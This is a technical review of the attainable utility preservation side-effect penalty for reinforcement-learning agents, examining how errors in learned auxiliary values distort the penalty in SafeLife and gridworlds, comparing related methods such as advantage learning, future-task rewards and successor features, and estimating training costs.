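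Turner and colleagues suggest as future work that the agent could learn the auxiliary *advantage with respect to inaction* instead of the Q-function. This advantage is the difference Q(s,a) − Q(s,∅), so AUP could use its absolute value as the penalty without subtracting anything. They didn't test the idea, but researchers have learned advantages directly for decades, for much the same reason.

The ordinary advantage is A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Subtracting the no-op's advantage from the action's gives the difference in Q-values that AUP uses, because V(s) cancels. *Advantage Updating* (Baird, 1993) proposed learning advantages for control problems with very short time steps, where a single action hardly matters and the Q-values in a state are therefore nearly equal. On one simple simulated control problem, the method learned slightly faster than Q-learning when time steps were long and there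 was no noise, and more than 100,000 times faster when steps were short or there was noise.

Later work confirmed the cause. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the gaps between Q-values shrink in proportion to the length of the time step. Baird's remedy is to learn the advantage divided by that length, which doesn't shrink. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) proves that Q-learning collapses as the steps approach zero, while suitably scaled advantage updating does not. It also extends the method to deep networks. SafeLife's steps have a fixed length, so its gaps don't vanish in this way, and a speed-up like Baird's is unlikely. But a network that outputs the difference itself can be trained for accuracy on a small quantity instead of a large one.

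The *dueling network* of Wang and colleagues is a simpler option. It has one output for the value of the state and another for the advantage of each action, and adds them to get Q-values. Because a constant could move from one output to the other without changing the sum, the network also subtracts the average advantage. For AUP, designers could subtract the no-op's advantage instead:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - A(s,\varnothing)$$

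V(s) would then estimate the value of doing nothing, and the rest of the Q-value would be the difference that AUP needs. The original dueling network outscored a similar network without the split on 43 of 57 Atari games. In a small test with known Q-values, the two did about equally well with 5 actions, and the dueling network did better with 10 and 20. SafeLife has at least nine actions, so a dueling network might help there. However, it would still be trained on the error in the whole Q-value, so it could reach a low training error even if its output didn't depend on the action.

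Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021) train the advantage more directly in *Direct Advantage Estimation*. They describe it as the causal effect of an action, compared with what the agent would normally do. In their example, the agent repeatedly chooses between "up", which earns 1, and "down", which earns 0, and the next state is the same either way. The Q-value of "up" changes whenever the agent's future choices change, but the difference between "up" and "down" is always 1. They also found that advantages changed less than Q-values while a PPO agent learned a simplified version of the game Breakout. This stability could help AUP, whose auxiliary agent also changes its policy throughout training.

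A second example from Pan and colleagues shows why the agent can't discard values altogether. Suppose it chooses between two rooms and gets no reward for the choice. On the next step, the first room gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. Each room offers only one action, so the advantage inside it is zero. An agent that learned only from its immediate reward and the next state's advantage would get zero for both choices and rate the rooms as equally good. AUP would have the same problem with any damage whose effect on reward comes later, which includes most of the damage that matters.

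The solution is to learn from longer stretches of experience. The method fits the total reward as the value of the starting state plus the advantages of the actions taken, and uses a value estimate for rewards after the last step. It works with PPO, and it outperformed a standard way of estimating advantages in most of the environments tested.

The original method needs experience from the policy it is evaluating. If AUP instead learned its auxiliary advantages while the agent did its task, it would have to separate the effects of actions from luck, such as a spawner producing a cell at a convenient moment. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) does this by adding a term for chance and learning a model of the environment's randomness. The model predicts short codes for the next observation instead of whole pictures,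 which reduces the compute needed to train it. On 47 Atari games, the agent performed about as well as Rainbow, a strong variant of DQN, with a tenth of the data.

Learning the difference between Q-values directly would help AUP mainly by making the error smaller. If the learned difference has an error with standard deviation u, the average false penalty is 0.80u before multiplying by λ. At u = 0.5 this is 0.40, compared with 0.56 for two independent Q-values with errors of the same size. If direct learning also reduced u to 0.05, the average false penalty would be 0.04. Nobody has measured u for an AUP agent, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

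Even if a network learned the difference directly, taking the absolute value would still turn any remaining error into a positive penalty, and doing nothing would still incur no penalty. Direct learning also wouldn't help penalize damage that the encoder's reward doesn't reflect, because the true difference is already close to zero and a more accurate network would only estimate that small value more closely.

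## Where the errors come from and what they have been measured to do

An error cancels out of the AUP penalty if it affects an action and the no-op equally, so only errors that differ between the two matter. Several parts of the training method can produce such errors. Nobody has measured their size in AUP's auxiliary network, but researchers have checked similar networks against true values. One team has also compared exact and learned values in a different method for avoiding side effects.

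### The values of an imperfect policy

The penalty is defined using optimal Q-values, but Turner and colleagues substitute learned ones. The auxiliary agent's PPO policy is partly random, and its training includes a small bonus for varied actions. A network trained on that agent's experience estimates the reward this imperfect policy would collect, so even a perfectly accurate estimate can give the wrong penalty.

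The penalty can be too small when the auxiliary policy is suboptimal. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step that begins with a green block intact. An optimal auxiliary agent would never break the block, so with γ = 0.97 destroying it lowers the auxiliary value by 32.3, and at λ = 0.1 the penalty is 3.2. Now suppose the auxiliary policy breaks the block by accident on 5% of steps. The block wouldn't have lasted long anyway, so destroying it now lowers the value by only 12.4, and the penalty falls to 1.2.

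The penalty can also be too large. Suppose the auxiliary reward is instead 1 for every step that begins with a crate in its original place, and the agent could push the crate back within three steps. With optimal values, the penalty for moving the crate is at most 0.28. If the auxiliary policy never learned to push crates back, its values are the same as if the move were permanent, and the penalty is 3.2. An agent with both of these auxiliary policies would be penalized more for moving a crate than for destroying a green block. The bound on penalties for reversible changes doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the auxiliary agent would reverse a change whenever doing so increased its return.

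Fixing either penalty requires a better auxiliary policy, not a closer fit of the network to the same policy. Turner and colleagues don't report how close their policy came to the best possible auxiliary reward after its million training steps.

### Maximums over noisy estimates

Q-learning estimates optimal values directly, which avoids the problem of an imperfect policy but introduces an upward bias. Each update uses the highest estimated value in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. For example, if nine actions all have a true value of 10 and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, the highest of the nine estimates is 10.74 on average.

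The inflated value becomes part of the target for the previous state, and that state's inflated maximum then becomes part of the target for the state before it. If every state had independent errors of this size, the overestimates would build up to about 24 at γ = 0.97. Real errors are correlated, so the build-up should be smaller.

*Double Q-learning*, an older remedy for overestimation in tabular Q-learning, trains two Q-functions and uses one to choose the best next action and the other to estimate its value. If the first overrates an action by chance, the second will probably give it a lower value. Double DQN, the usual version for neural networks, trains only one network and uses an older copy of it to estimate the chosen action's value, so the two share many of their errors. To measure the effect of this, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, compared each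 network's predictions with the discounted rewards its agent went on to collect in 57 Atari games. Double DQN overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Their algorithm, which trains both Q-functions, reduced the overestimation in 42 games and scored higher than Double DQN in 47.

More separation between the two Q-functions lowered the value estimates further. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave each Q-function its own network, the estimates often fell below the true returns, and the agents scored somewhat worse than those whose Q-functions shared most of a network. They conclude that overestimation can help or harm an agent, depending on the situation.

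Overestimation harms AUP only because it varies from board to board. Its size depends on how noisy the network is on a given board and how many nearly equal options the agent has there. If the network overestimates the board after an action by 24 and the board after waiting by 20, the difference in Q-values is wrong by almost 4. Nagarajan and colleagues report an average over whole episodes, which can't be used to detect errors of this kind.

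The SafeLife agents probably avoid most of this problem, because PPO's critic normally learns from the rewards its own policy collected and takes no maximum. The problem would return if designers trained the auxiliary Q-functions with deep Q-learning. It also affects the Q-tables in the 2019 gridworlds, at least until they converge.

### Boards the auxiliary agent seldom saw

After it is frozen, the auxiliary network evaluates boards where a different agent has filled goal squares or cleared red cells, though the auxiliary agent had no incentive to do either.

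Coverage of *actions* may also be a problem. If the network learns only from the action just taken, it learns about the no-op only when the auxiliary agent does nothing. Every penalty depends on the no-op's value. If the agent does nothing on 1% of its steps, a million steps supply 10,000 direct corrections to that value, spread over all the boards the agent visits. The agent may choose the no-op even less often once it becomes good at its auxiliary goal.

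A robotics benchmark gives some evidence that poor coverage can ruin a learned estimate of this sort. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) tested a safety layer that takes control when the estimated chance of getting back to a starting state falls too low. As a trap in a navigation task grew, the share of runs that ended stuck rose from 0% to 21% and then 88%, while a version that used exact values from the simulator stayed at 0%. They attribute the failures to limited training coverage. In a second task, where a robot arm pushed a cube near a table edge, the learned value predicted falls accurately, but even the exact version couldn't prevent them because the arm couldn't reach around to stop the cube. The navigation result supports the worry about coverage because the learned value resembles an auxiliary Q-value. However, the safety layer overrides actions instead of penalizing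 them during training, so the percentages don't carry over to AUP.

### Long horizons

A discount factor γ close to 1 makes auxiliary values harder to learn because they depend on rewards further in the future. In the simplest case, where each update replaces the old estimate and the environment has no randomness, one full sweep through the table of values multiplies the largest error by γ or less. Reducing the error to 1% of its starting size takes at most 152 sweeps at γ = 0.97, 1,149 at 0.996 and 4,603 at 0.999.

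Turner and colleagues saw signs of this in 2019. In the gridworld with the crate, AUP worked best at a γ of about 0.996 and got worse as γ approached 1. They attribute the decline to the auxiliary Q-values taking more samples to learn as γ rises. This is plausible because the amount of training was fixed, but they judged the agents by their behaviour and didn't report the errors in the learned Q-values. If they are right, learning error can spoil the penalty even in a world with a few dozen states, where a table can represent the true values exactly.

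Lowering γ makes the penalty for ordinary movement relatively larger and makes the penalty less sensitive to delayed harm. At the SafeLife value of 0.97, an auxiliary reward 100 steps away counts for less than 5% of an immediate one. The SafeLife agents therefore have an easier learning problem than they would at 0.996, but their penalty mostly reflects the reward the auxiliary agent could collect over the next few dozen steps.

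### PPO critics compared with actual returns

Two studies outside side-effects research have tested whether PPO's critics can distinguish good choices from slightly worse ones. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) studied language models being trained with PPO to solve mathematics problems step by step. Because a partial solution is text, they could have the model complete it many times and count how often the answer was right. This gave them a close estimate of the partial solution's true value to compare with the critic's estimate.

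The critic's values were biased, and its rankings of alternative next steps were barely better than chance. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps hardly changed the probability of a correct answer, so the critic was ranking options with nearly equal values. AUP also compares nearly equal values whenever the agent makes an ordinary move.

Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, used a trading game with a known mathematical solution, in which a PPO agent plays a broker who decides how fast to trade. When one group of clients placed no orders, one of the two PPO designs came close to the known solution. When those clients traded at random, both designs were inaccurate, and simulated returns showed that the critics could not reliably rank nearby actions.

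These results make it harder to assume that a PPO critic gets small differences in value right just because its agent has learned something. They are weaker evidence about large differences, because two slightly different trading speeds are much closer in value than waiting and destroying a green block might be. The language-model critic also estimated one value per state, whereas AUP's network has a separate output for each action. AUP's penalties are probably least reliable for harmless moves and slight damage, where the errors are large relative to the true differences.

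### Exact and learned values in the future-task study

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to showing how learned values affect an agent's side effects. It tests the same kind of agent with exact auxiliary values and with values from a neural network. The method assumes that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do another task in the same place later. For example, a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room can't later put flowers in it.

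The agent therefore earns an auxiliary reward for being able to complete possible future tasks:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

Each future task i is to reach one goal state, and F(i) is the probability of that task. Krakovna and colleagues treat all goal states as equally likely. N_i(s) is the number of steps the best policy needs to reach the goal state from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, and β is the weight on future tasks.

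Suppose there are 100 possible goal states, the vase is whole in half of them, and every goal the agent can still reach is 10 steps away. With γ = 0.99, each reachable goal is worth 0.90. A robot that finishes with the vase intact can reach all 100 goals, so its auxiliary reward is 0.90 at β = 1. If it breaks the vase, it can reach only 50, and its auxiliary reward is 0.45. The loss of 0.45 is far larger than the 0.02 it could gain by taking the shortcut.

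A reward for keeping options open can also encourage meddling. In one test environment, a sushi restaurant, a customer will eat a dish when it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. The agent can protect future tasks that involve the dish by taking it off the belt. To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start of the episode. The real agent gets credit for a goal only once both agents have reached it, so the exponent N in γ^N becomes the larger of their two step counts. The reference agent can't reach goals that need the uneaten dish, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it. In environments without randomness, this version creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

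#### One network for many goals

Exact values require a separate calculation for every goal. The learned version uses a *goal-conditioned value network*, also called a universal value function approximator, which estimates the value of a given state for a given goal. Its origin network turns the current state into five numbers, and its goal network turns the goal state into five more. The program multiplies each number in the first list by the matching number in the second, adds the products, and applies a sigmoid function to convert the total to a value between 0 and 1.

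If each list had two numbers instead of five, an origin code of (1.2, −0.4) and a goal code of (2.0, 1.0) would have a dot product of 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.0, which the sigmoid turns into 0.88. At γ = 0.95, that value corresponds to a goal between two and three steps away. The same origin code can be combined with any goal code, so what the network learns about one goal can improve its estimates for others.

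The program stores 100 states the agent has visited. Whenever the agent visits a state that isn't stored, that state has a 1% chance of replacing a random stored one. After each step, the program picks 10 stored states as goals and updates the value for each, using the maximum over the next actions. Using the maximum risks the overestimation described above, although the sigmoid keeps any value from exceeding 1.

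#### What the learned values changed

The agents trained in four environments where the fastest route has side effects. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path. In Box, the quickest route pushes a box into a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. In the two Soko-coin environments, the agent collects two or three coins and can reach them faster by pushing as many boxes into places where they get stuck. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode over the last 1,000 episodes of training.

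| Environment | No auxiliary reward | Exact values | Learned values | Side effects avoided with learned values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 88% |
| Box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 | 78% |
| Soko-coin-2 | 2 | 0 | 0.53 | 74% |
| Soko-coin-3 | 3 | Ran out of memory | 1.04 | 65% |

Agents using exact values avoided every side effect, and Krakovna and colleagues confirmed that these agents had found the best policy for their auxiliary reward. The agents still avoided most side effects when the values were learned, but the share they avoided fell from one environment to the next. The reason to accept this loss is that only the learned version could run in Soko-coin-3.

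Errors in learned values may produce a minority of agents that do damage every time, which an average over many agents can make look like an occasional slip. Krakovna and colleagues report an average of 0.12 ± 0.05 for 50 agents in Vase. If 6 of those agents always broke the vase and the other 44 never did, the average would be 0.12 with a standard error of 0.05. Similarly, 11 bad agents out of 50 would fit the Box result of 0.22 ± 0.06. The agents took no random actions in the last 1,000 episodes, so one that had settled on a harmful route would have kept taking it.

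The sushi results show that errors can also weaken an unwanted incentive. Without the reference agent, the agent interfered with the dish in every episode when it used exact values and in 64% of episodes when it used learned ones. With the reference agent, the rate was 0% for exact values and 5% for learned ones.

#### Why the gap isn't purely the network's fault

Krakovna and colleagues' two versions differed in several other ways. The exact agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and the learned ones 0.95. A two-step detour reduces the discounted task reward by 2% at 0.99 but by almost 10% at 0.95, so the learned agents had more to gain from harmful shortcuts. In Soko-coin-2, the exact agents also trained for a million episodes and the learned ones for only 100,000.

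The rule for choosing β probably worked in the opposite direction. Krakovna and colleagues used the highest value on a list that still let exact agents earn the full task reward, but they required learned agents to earn only 90% of it. The looser rule allows a heavier weight on future tasks, which should reduce side effects. The exact results come from 10 random seeds and the learned ones from 50, which affects the precision of the averages but shouldn't favour either version. With all these differences, the rise from 0 to 0.53 in Soko-coin-2 doesn't measure approximation error alone.

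The method also differs from AUP in rewarding the agent for what it can still do, whereas AUP penalizes both gains and losses in ability. Without the reference agent, it has no step like AUP's that turns noise into a false penalty. It also compares outcomes with inaction from the start of the episode, while AUP makes a new comparison at each step. Suppose a robot opens the door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door again. AUP gives it no reason to do so, because once the door is open, the vase will break if the robot does nothing. The future-task reward compares the outcome with one in which the door was never opened, so the robot gets more reward for closing it.

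A NeurIPS reviewer of *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) asked whether the auxiliary reward would add variance and make training harder. The team replied that it probably did, since the reward keeps changing while the agent learns it. They had tried freezing the reward after an initial period of exploration, as AUP does with its network, but the results varied just as much.

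The same reviewer doubted that a set of future tasks could cover everything worth protecting. In a museum, the robot would need a task for each statue. This concern is stronger for the learned version, because its network is trained only on goals from its store of 100 states. Two of the three reviewers also questioned whether gridworlds were enough of a test.

### The dispute over latent dimension

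For SafeLife, the only evidence of how well AUP's auxiliary agents learned is the auxiliary reward they collected during training, which Turner and colleagues plotted for encoders with different latent dimensions Z. The amounts aren't comparable between runs, so Turner and colleagues judged learning by how steeply each curve rose, and concluded that rewards with more latent dimensions were harder to learn. They presume the Q-functions for those harder rewards were poor, which would help explain why a larger Z usually meant more side effects in their sweep.

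A reviewer of Turner and colleagues' paper saw this as a flaw in the experiment. If a larger Z also produces a worse Q-function, the sweep can't separate the effect of a richer auxiliary reward from the effect of a less accurate Q-function. The published paper reports no experiment that separates the two, so it doesn't show whether a reward with 16 latent dimensions would protect green cells better than a reward with one if both networks were equally accurate.

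The reviewer's objection is sound, and the problem is slightly worse than the reviewer described, because raising Z at a fixed λ also makes the penalty heavier. The reward curves show whether the auxiliary policy improved, not whether the Q-values were right, so they don't settle the matter either. If the agent's actions have little effect on the auxiliary reward, the curve stays flat even when the network is perfectly accurate.

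An experimenter could isolate the effect of Z by scaling the rewards so that they all vary by the same amount, and training the networks for larger Z until their Q-values are as accurate as those for Z = 1. Any remaining difference in side effects would then come from the reward itself. This requires a way to measure accuracy, which Turner and colleagues' paper doesn't provide because it never compares learned Q-values with true ones.

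### A test of the auxiliary network

SafeLife would allow such a comparison, because a program can copy a board and play each copy forward. An experimenter would save a board that the second agent reached, take the action being tested on one copy and the no-op on the other, and let the auxiliary policy play both for 150 steps. At γ = 0.97, rewards after that point carry only about 1% of the total weight. The average difference in discounted auxiliary reward over many repetitions estimates the true difference for that policy, and the frozen network's predicted difference should match it.

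Using the same random numbers on both copies would greatly reduce the number of repetitions needed. If the total reward has a standard deviation of 5 across runs, estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.25 would take 800 repetitions with independent runs, but only 80 if shared random numbers gave the two totals a correlation of 0.9. At 300 steps per repetition, testing one action on each of 100 boards would then take 2.4 million steps, about half the length of a normal AUP run. The correlation would probably be lower on levels with spawners, where a small difference between the boards can grow quickly.

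The same method could show where the errors come from:

- Repeating the test on boards from the auxiliary agent's own training would show how much accuracy the network loses on unfamiliar boards.
- Letting a much better trained auxiliary policy play out the copies would show how much the penalty suffers from the imperfect policy. On boards small enough for a table, exact optimal values could take that policy's place.
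- Testing ordinary moves separately from actions that destroy green cells would show how much of the penalty is false and how much real damage the network misses.

The last comparison matters most for AUP, because an average over all actions would mostly reflect ordinary moves.

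## What the extra training costs and how to reduce it

An AUP run in SafeLife takes about a third more computing time than a PPO run with no penalty. Turner and colleagues give these figures for a single run:

| Training method | GPU hours | Compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6 | – |
| State-change penalty | 6 | The same |
| AUP, random projection | 7.5 | 25% more |
| AUP, encoder | 8 | 33% more |
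| DQN | 16 | 167% more |

Subtracting a penalty takes little time, since the state-change penalty adds no measurable time to training. AUP takes longer because it has to learn the auxiliary values, and Turner and colleagues attribute the extra time largely to preprocessing. The auxiliary reward comes from a picture of the board, which the program has to draw and shrink, while plain PPO reads the board from SafeLife's internal description. The random projection also needs pictures but has no autoencoder, and it still takes 1.5 hours longer than PPO. Training the autoencoder therefore probably accounts for only about half an hour of AUP's two extra hours. This split is rough because the team used two different graphics cards and doesn't report which runs used which.

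An encoder that worked from the internal description would not need rendered images and could distinguish cell types that look equally bright. Turner and colleagues don't report trying this.

### Steps before the task begins

Environment steps matter more than GPU hours for a physical robot, which can't speed up its own experience. An AUP agent starts on its task only after the first 1.1 million of its 5 million training steps, or 22%. Turner and colleagues still call the overhead minimal, because AUP reached PPO's final reward about when PPO did on append-still-easy and append-spawn.

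"About the same time" slightly understates how much longer AUP takes than PPO, especially in computing time. On append-still-easy, PPO needed 2 million steps, which take about 2.4 GPU hours. AUP needed 2.5 million steps, which take about 4 GPU hours if its extra time is spread evenly over the run, and about 5 if it all falls in the first 1.1 million steps.

Designers can train the auxiliary network once, freeze it, and reuse it across several runs, because it depends on neither λ nor the task reward. Testing four values of λ takes 20 million steps if each run starts from scratch, but 16.7 million if all four share one encoder and one auxiliary network. But any errors in the shared auxiliary network then affect all four agents.

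### Whether the penalty also guides learning

AUP could catch up with PPO because it learned the task in fewer steps once it started. This faster learning is the main evidence for Turner and colleagues' hypothesis that the penalty acts as a shaping reward.

They don't propose a mechanism, but one is easy to imagine for append tasks. The agent loses points when cells it has placed on goal squares die, and an agent that breaks patterns carelessly will often break its own. A penalty for destroying stable patterns could teach it to leave finished work alone, and would give it feedback at every step, while the task reward arrives only occasionally. This would be less useful on prune tasks, where the agent has to destroy things, and AUP only matched PPO there.

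The results on append-still don't fit, since AUP earned less than PPO on that task. The penalty was also weak while the agent was catching up, with λ at only about 0.037 by step 2.5 million, a little over a third of its final value. In the sweep, the default AUP agent earned slightly less than PPO, so even if AUP learned faster, it didn't achieve a better final result.

An experimenter could test the hypothesis by taking penalties from an untrained auxiliary network and scaling them to the same average size. If the agent still learned faster than PPO, the speedup could not come from the auxiliary goal. Until someone runs such a test, it would be unwise to assume that the penalty will speed up learning enough to make up for the extra training it requires.

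### The price of more auxiliary rewards

The overhead stays modest only because the default setting has a single auxiliary reward. Each further reward needs its own million steps. If the agent still gets 3.9 million steps on its task, the totals are:

| Auxiliary rewards | Steps of auxiliary training | Steps in the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 5 million |
| 2 | 2 million | 6 million |
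| 4 | 4 million | 8 million |
| 8 | 8 million | 12 million |
| 30 | 30 million | 34 million |

Training on eight auxiliary rewards takes 8 million steps before the task begins, more than the whole standard run. Based on the GPU hours above, a run with eight rewards would take an estimated 19 to 29 hours, depending on how much of AUP's extra time is spent in the auxiliary phase. A run with the 30 rewards used in the 2019 gridworlds would take 34 million steps.

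In SafeLife, one auxiliary reward worked better than four or eight, so there was no evidence that adding more would justify the extra training. But the sweep was a poor test of this, and a larger environment might contain damage that no single auxiliary reward would reflect. Turner and colleagues expected separate training for each reward to become a problem and suggested off-policy learning as the solution.

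### Learning every Q-function from the same experience

An *off-policy* algorithm such as Q-learning can learn about one policy from steps the agent took while following another. Suppose the agent moves to a new board, and the board it left has a reward of 0.40 under one auxiliary reward function and −0.81 under another. If the network values the best next action at 10 under the first function and 5 under the second, then with γ = 0.97 the targets are 0.40 + 0.97 × 10 = 10.1 and −0.81 + 0.97 × 5 = 4.04. The program can compute both targets, and a third for the task, from the same step. This is called *joint training*, and the tabular version of AUP already used it.

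Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) showed in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* that joint training works with neural networks and images. They argue that learning many rewards efficiently from one stream of experience requires off-policy learning. Their agent, UNREAL, learns its main task with an on-policy algorithm related to PPO. It also stores its recent experience and applies Q-learning to it to learn values for a set of auxiliary goals. Some of these goals are to change the pixels in each region of the screen as much as possible. Others are to activate particular units in the agent's own network, which is similar to AUP's use of an encoder output as a reward. The agent uses the same network for all the goals, except in the final layers.

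On a set of three-dimensional mazes, UNREAL reached 87% of expert human performance, compared with 54% for the same agent without the additions, and it learned about ten times faster. Part of this gain comes from reward prediction and extra training of the main value function, which Jaderberg and colleagues added alongside the auxiliary goals. They used the auxiliary goals only to improve the shared layers and did not study side effects. Their design suggests that AUP could keep PPO for the task and learn its auxiliary values from the same steps.

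Joint training would change the errors in the penalty as well as the amount of computation. The auxiliary network would train on the boards the task agent visits, which would remove the mismatch caused by training it with a different agent. But it would seldom see anyone pursue the auxiliary goals well, so it would have to piece together good behaviour from fragments. Q-learning would also bring back the overestimation caused by taking maximums. The penalty would keep changing while the agent learned from it, although λ could stay low until the auxiliary values had settled. Once the penalty worked, the agent would avoid damage and so stop collecting examples of it.

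Training for fewer steps might not reduce GPU hours. DQN, which learns from stored experience, took 16 hours, while PPO took 6. If DQN's runs were also 5 million steps long, a joint method that took as much time per step as DQN would have to finish in fewer than 2.5 million steps to beat AUP's 8 hours.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, used joint training with a penalty modelled on AUP. Their agent crosses a small gridworld and can smash vats in its way. Each step trains a DQN policy and updates a Q-function for each of several random rewards. Unlike AUP's penalty, theirs counts only losses of auxiliary value. In the simplest level, 99.5% of the vats survived with the penalty and 3.8% without it. In a harder level, the penalty raised survival only from 50% to 67%.

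These worlds are small enough for random rewards, so the experiment gives little evidence about learned auxiliary values in large ones. The rule that Tong and colleagues use to update the auxiliary values would also work poorly in SafeLife, because it never lowers a value. In a world without randomness, the rule quickly raises values toward the optimum. But SafeLife's spawners act randomly, so one lucky outcome would raise a value permanently.

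### A joint-training project in SafeLife

Joint training has been tried once in SafeLife, in a project at Oregon State University, where Turner and colleagues also worked. Saxena and Crowley describe the project in undated slides titled *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Navigation Environments*. Their agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square and has to avoid disturbing green cells on the way. It can go straight, turn left or right, destroy a green cell, or do nothing.

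They replaced the encoder with a convolutional network whose weights they set at random and never trained. Its outputs serve as the auxiliary rewards, so the method needs no exploration phase. A second network learns the task and all the auxiliary goals together. Its early layers are shared, and it has separate outputs for the task and the auxiliary goals, each built like the dueling network described earlier. Saxena and Crowley tried one, two, four and eight auxiliary rewards and reported the lowest side-effect score that each version achieved:

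| Method | Lowest side-effect score |
|---|---|
| DQN, no penalty | 5.165 |
| DQN with AUP, trained in two stages | 3 |
| Shared network, 1 auxiliary reward | 2.861 |
| Shared network, 2 auxiliary rewards | 2.806 |
| Shared network, 4 auxiliary rewards | 2 |
| Shared network, 8 auxiliary rewards | 2 |

They also report that the shared network converged in about 100,000 steps. The two-stage version took 2 million, half of them to learn the auxiliary values. If the result applied to other tasks, sharing the network would cut the number of steps by a factor of 20, and going from one auxiliary reward to eight would require almost no extra training.

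These numbers are much weaker evidence than they appear. A minimum shows the best moment of a run rather than the agent's usual behavior, and the slides don't give averages or the number of repeated runs. The difference between 3 and 2.861 could easily be due to chance. Saxena and Crowley also measured damage against the starting board rather than the board as it would have been without the agent, so their scores aren't comparable with those of Turner and colleagues. They list the append and prune tasks as future work.

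It isn't clear that the shared network used an AUP penalty. The slides show the ordinary training target for the task output, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, with no penalty subtracted. Saxena and Crowley also list not needing a no-op as an advantage of their method, whereas the AUP formula requires one. If the slides are complete, the auxiliary goals could have reduced side effects only by changing the shared layers. That would be an interesting result, but the method would be closer to UNREAL than to AUP.

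A second version of the network does include a penalty, which it predicts directly, much as Turner and colleagues had suggested learning the advantage relative to inaction. With this version, most episodes ran out of time before the agent reached the goal. The cause could be errors that make every action look harmful, or a λ that was too high. The formula may also be wrong. As the slides give it, training moves the task value *minus* the penalty towards the ordinary target, which would raise the task value of exactly the actions that deserve a penalty. The failure therefore isn't good evidence against predicting the penalty directly.

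### Successor features

Joint training still learns a separate set of values for each auxiliary reward. Most of this work is unnecessary when Z is larger than 1, because each of AUP's auxiliary rewards is a weighted sum of the same Z code numbers, and only the weights differ. The discounted total of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the code numbers' discounted totals, so a network can learn those totals once and apply any weights afterwards.

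Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call these totals *successor features*. For a policy π and an encoder E, they are

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}E(s_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

This is a list of Z numbers, each the discounted total of one code number that the agent can expect if it takes action a and then follows π. For an auxiliary reward with weights w_i, the Q-value is

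$$Q_i^{\pi}(s,a) = w_i\cdot\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

Suppose Z = 3, and the successor features are (10, −4, 6) for doing nothing and (7, −4, 8) for destroying a green cell. With the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.5), the two Q-values are 10.6 and 9.2, a difference of 1.4. With the weights (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), they are −1.4 and −1.3, a difference of 0.1. Each additional auxiliary reward would take a few more multiplications and no further steps in the environment.

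The method does not help at Z = 1, the default, because one encoder then supplies only one goal. The auxiliary rewards would also share errors, because a mistake in the Z numbers affects every Q-value computed from them. Averaging over many rewards would therefore reduce the variation in the false penalty much less.

The larger problem is that π is fixed. AUP's formula requires the optimal value for each auxiliary goal, and different goals need different policies. Changing the weights only evaluates the same policy against a different goal.

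Barreto and colleagues offer a partial remedy, *generalized policy improvement*. Designers train several policies and learn the successor features of each. For a new reward, they compute an action's value under every stored policy and keep the highest. If the values are accurate, the highest never exceeds the optimal value and is at least as close to it as any single policy's value. Training four policies for a million steps each could then provide values for 30 auxiliary rewards in 4 million steps instead of 30 million. But the penalty would still be wrong wherever the stored policies fall further short of the optimal value after an action than after waiting.

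Barreto and colleagues also prove a guarantee for an agent that always picks the action with the highest of these values. If every learned value is within ε of its true value, the agent's true value is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below that of the best stored policy. At γ = 0.97 and ε = 0.5, this allows a loss of 33.3, which is the largest value possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the guarantee is uninformative for errors of that size.

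### One network for many optimal policies

*Universal* successor features remove the need for a fixed policy by giving the network the weights as an extra input. For each set of weights, the network learns the successor features of the policy that is best for those weights. The program keeps drawing new weights during training, in the hope that the network will generalize to sets it hasn't seen.

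Research on this idea is now mostly called *zero-shot reinforcement learning*. The aim is to train an agent before anyone has chosen its task, so that it can act well on a new reward immediately. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) sorts such methods by how they store values and traces their errors to three sources. The method may fail to find the best policy among those it has learned, it may represent the new reward inaccurately, or the network may have learned the wrong values.

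AUP would avoid two of these errors with universal successor features. The network maps the weights directly to a policy, so no search is needed. The auxiliary rewards are weighted sums of the code by construction, so the code can represent them exactly. Only the network's own error remains, although it may grow because one network now has to cover many policies. In a small gridworld experiment, Di Ventura and colleagues found that the methods they compared had similar total errors, but from different sources.

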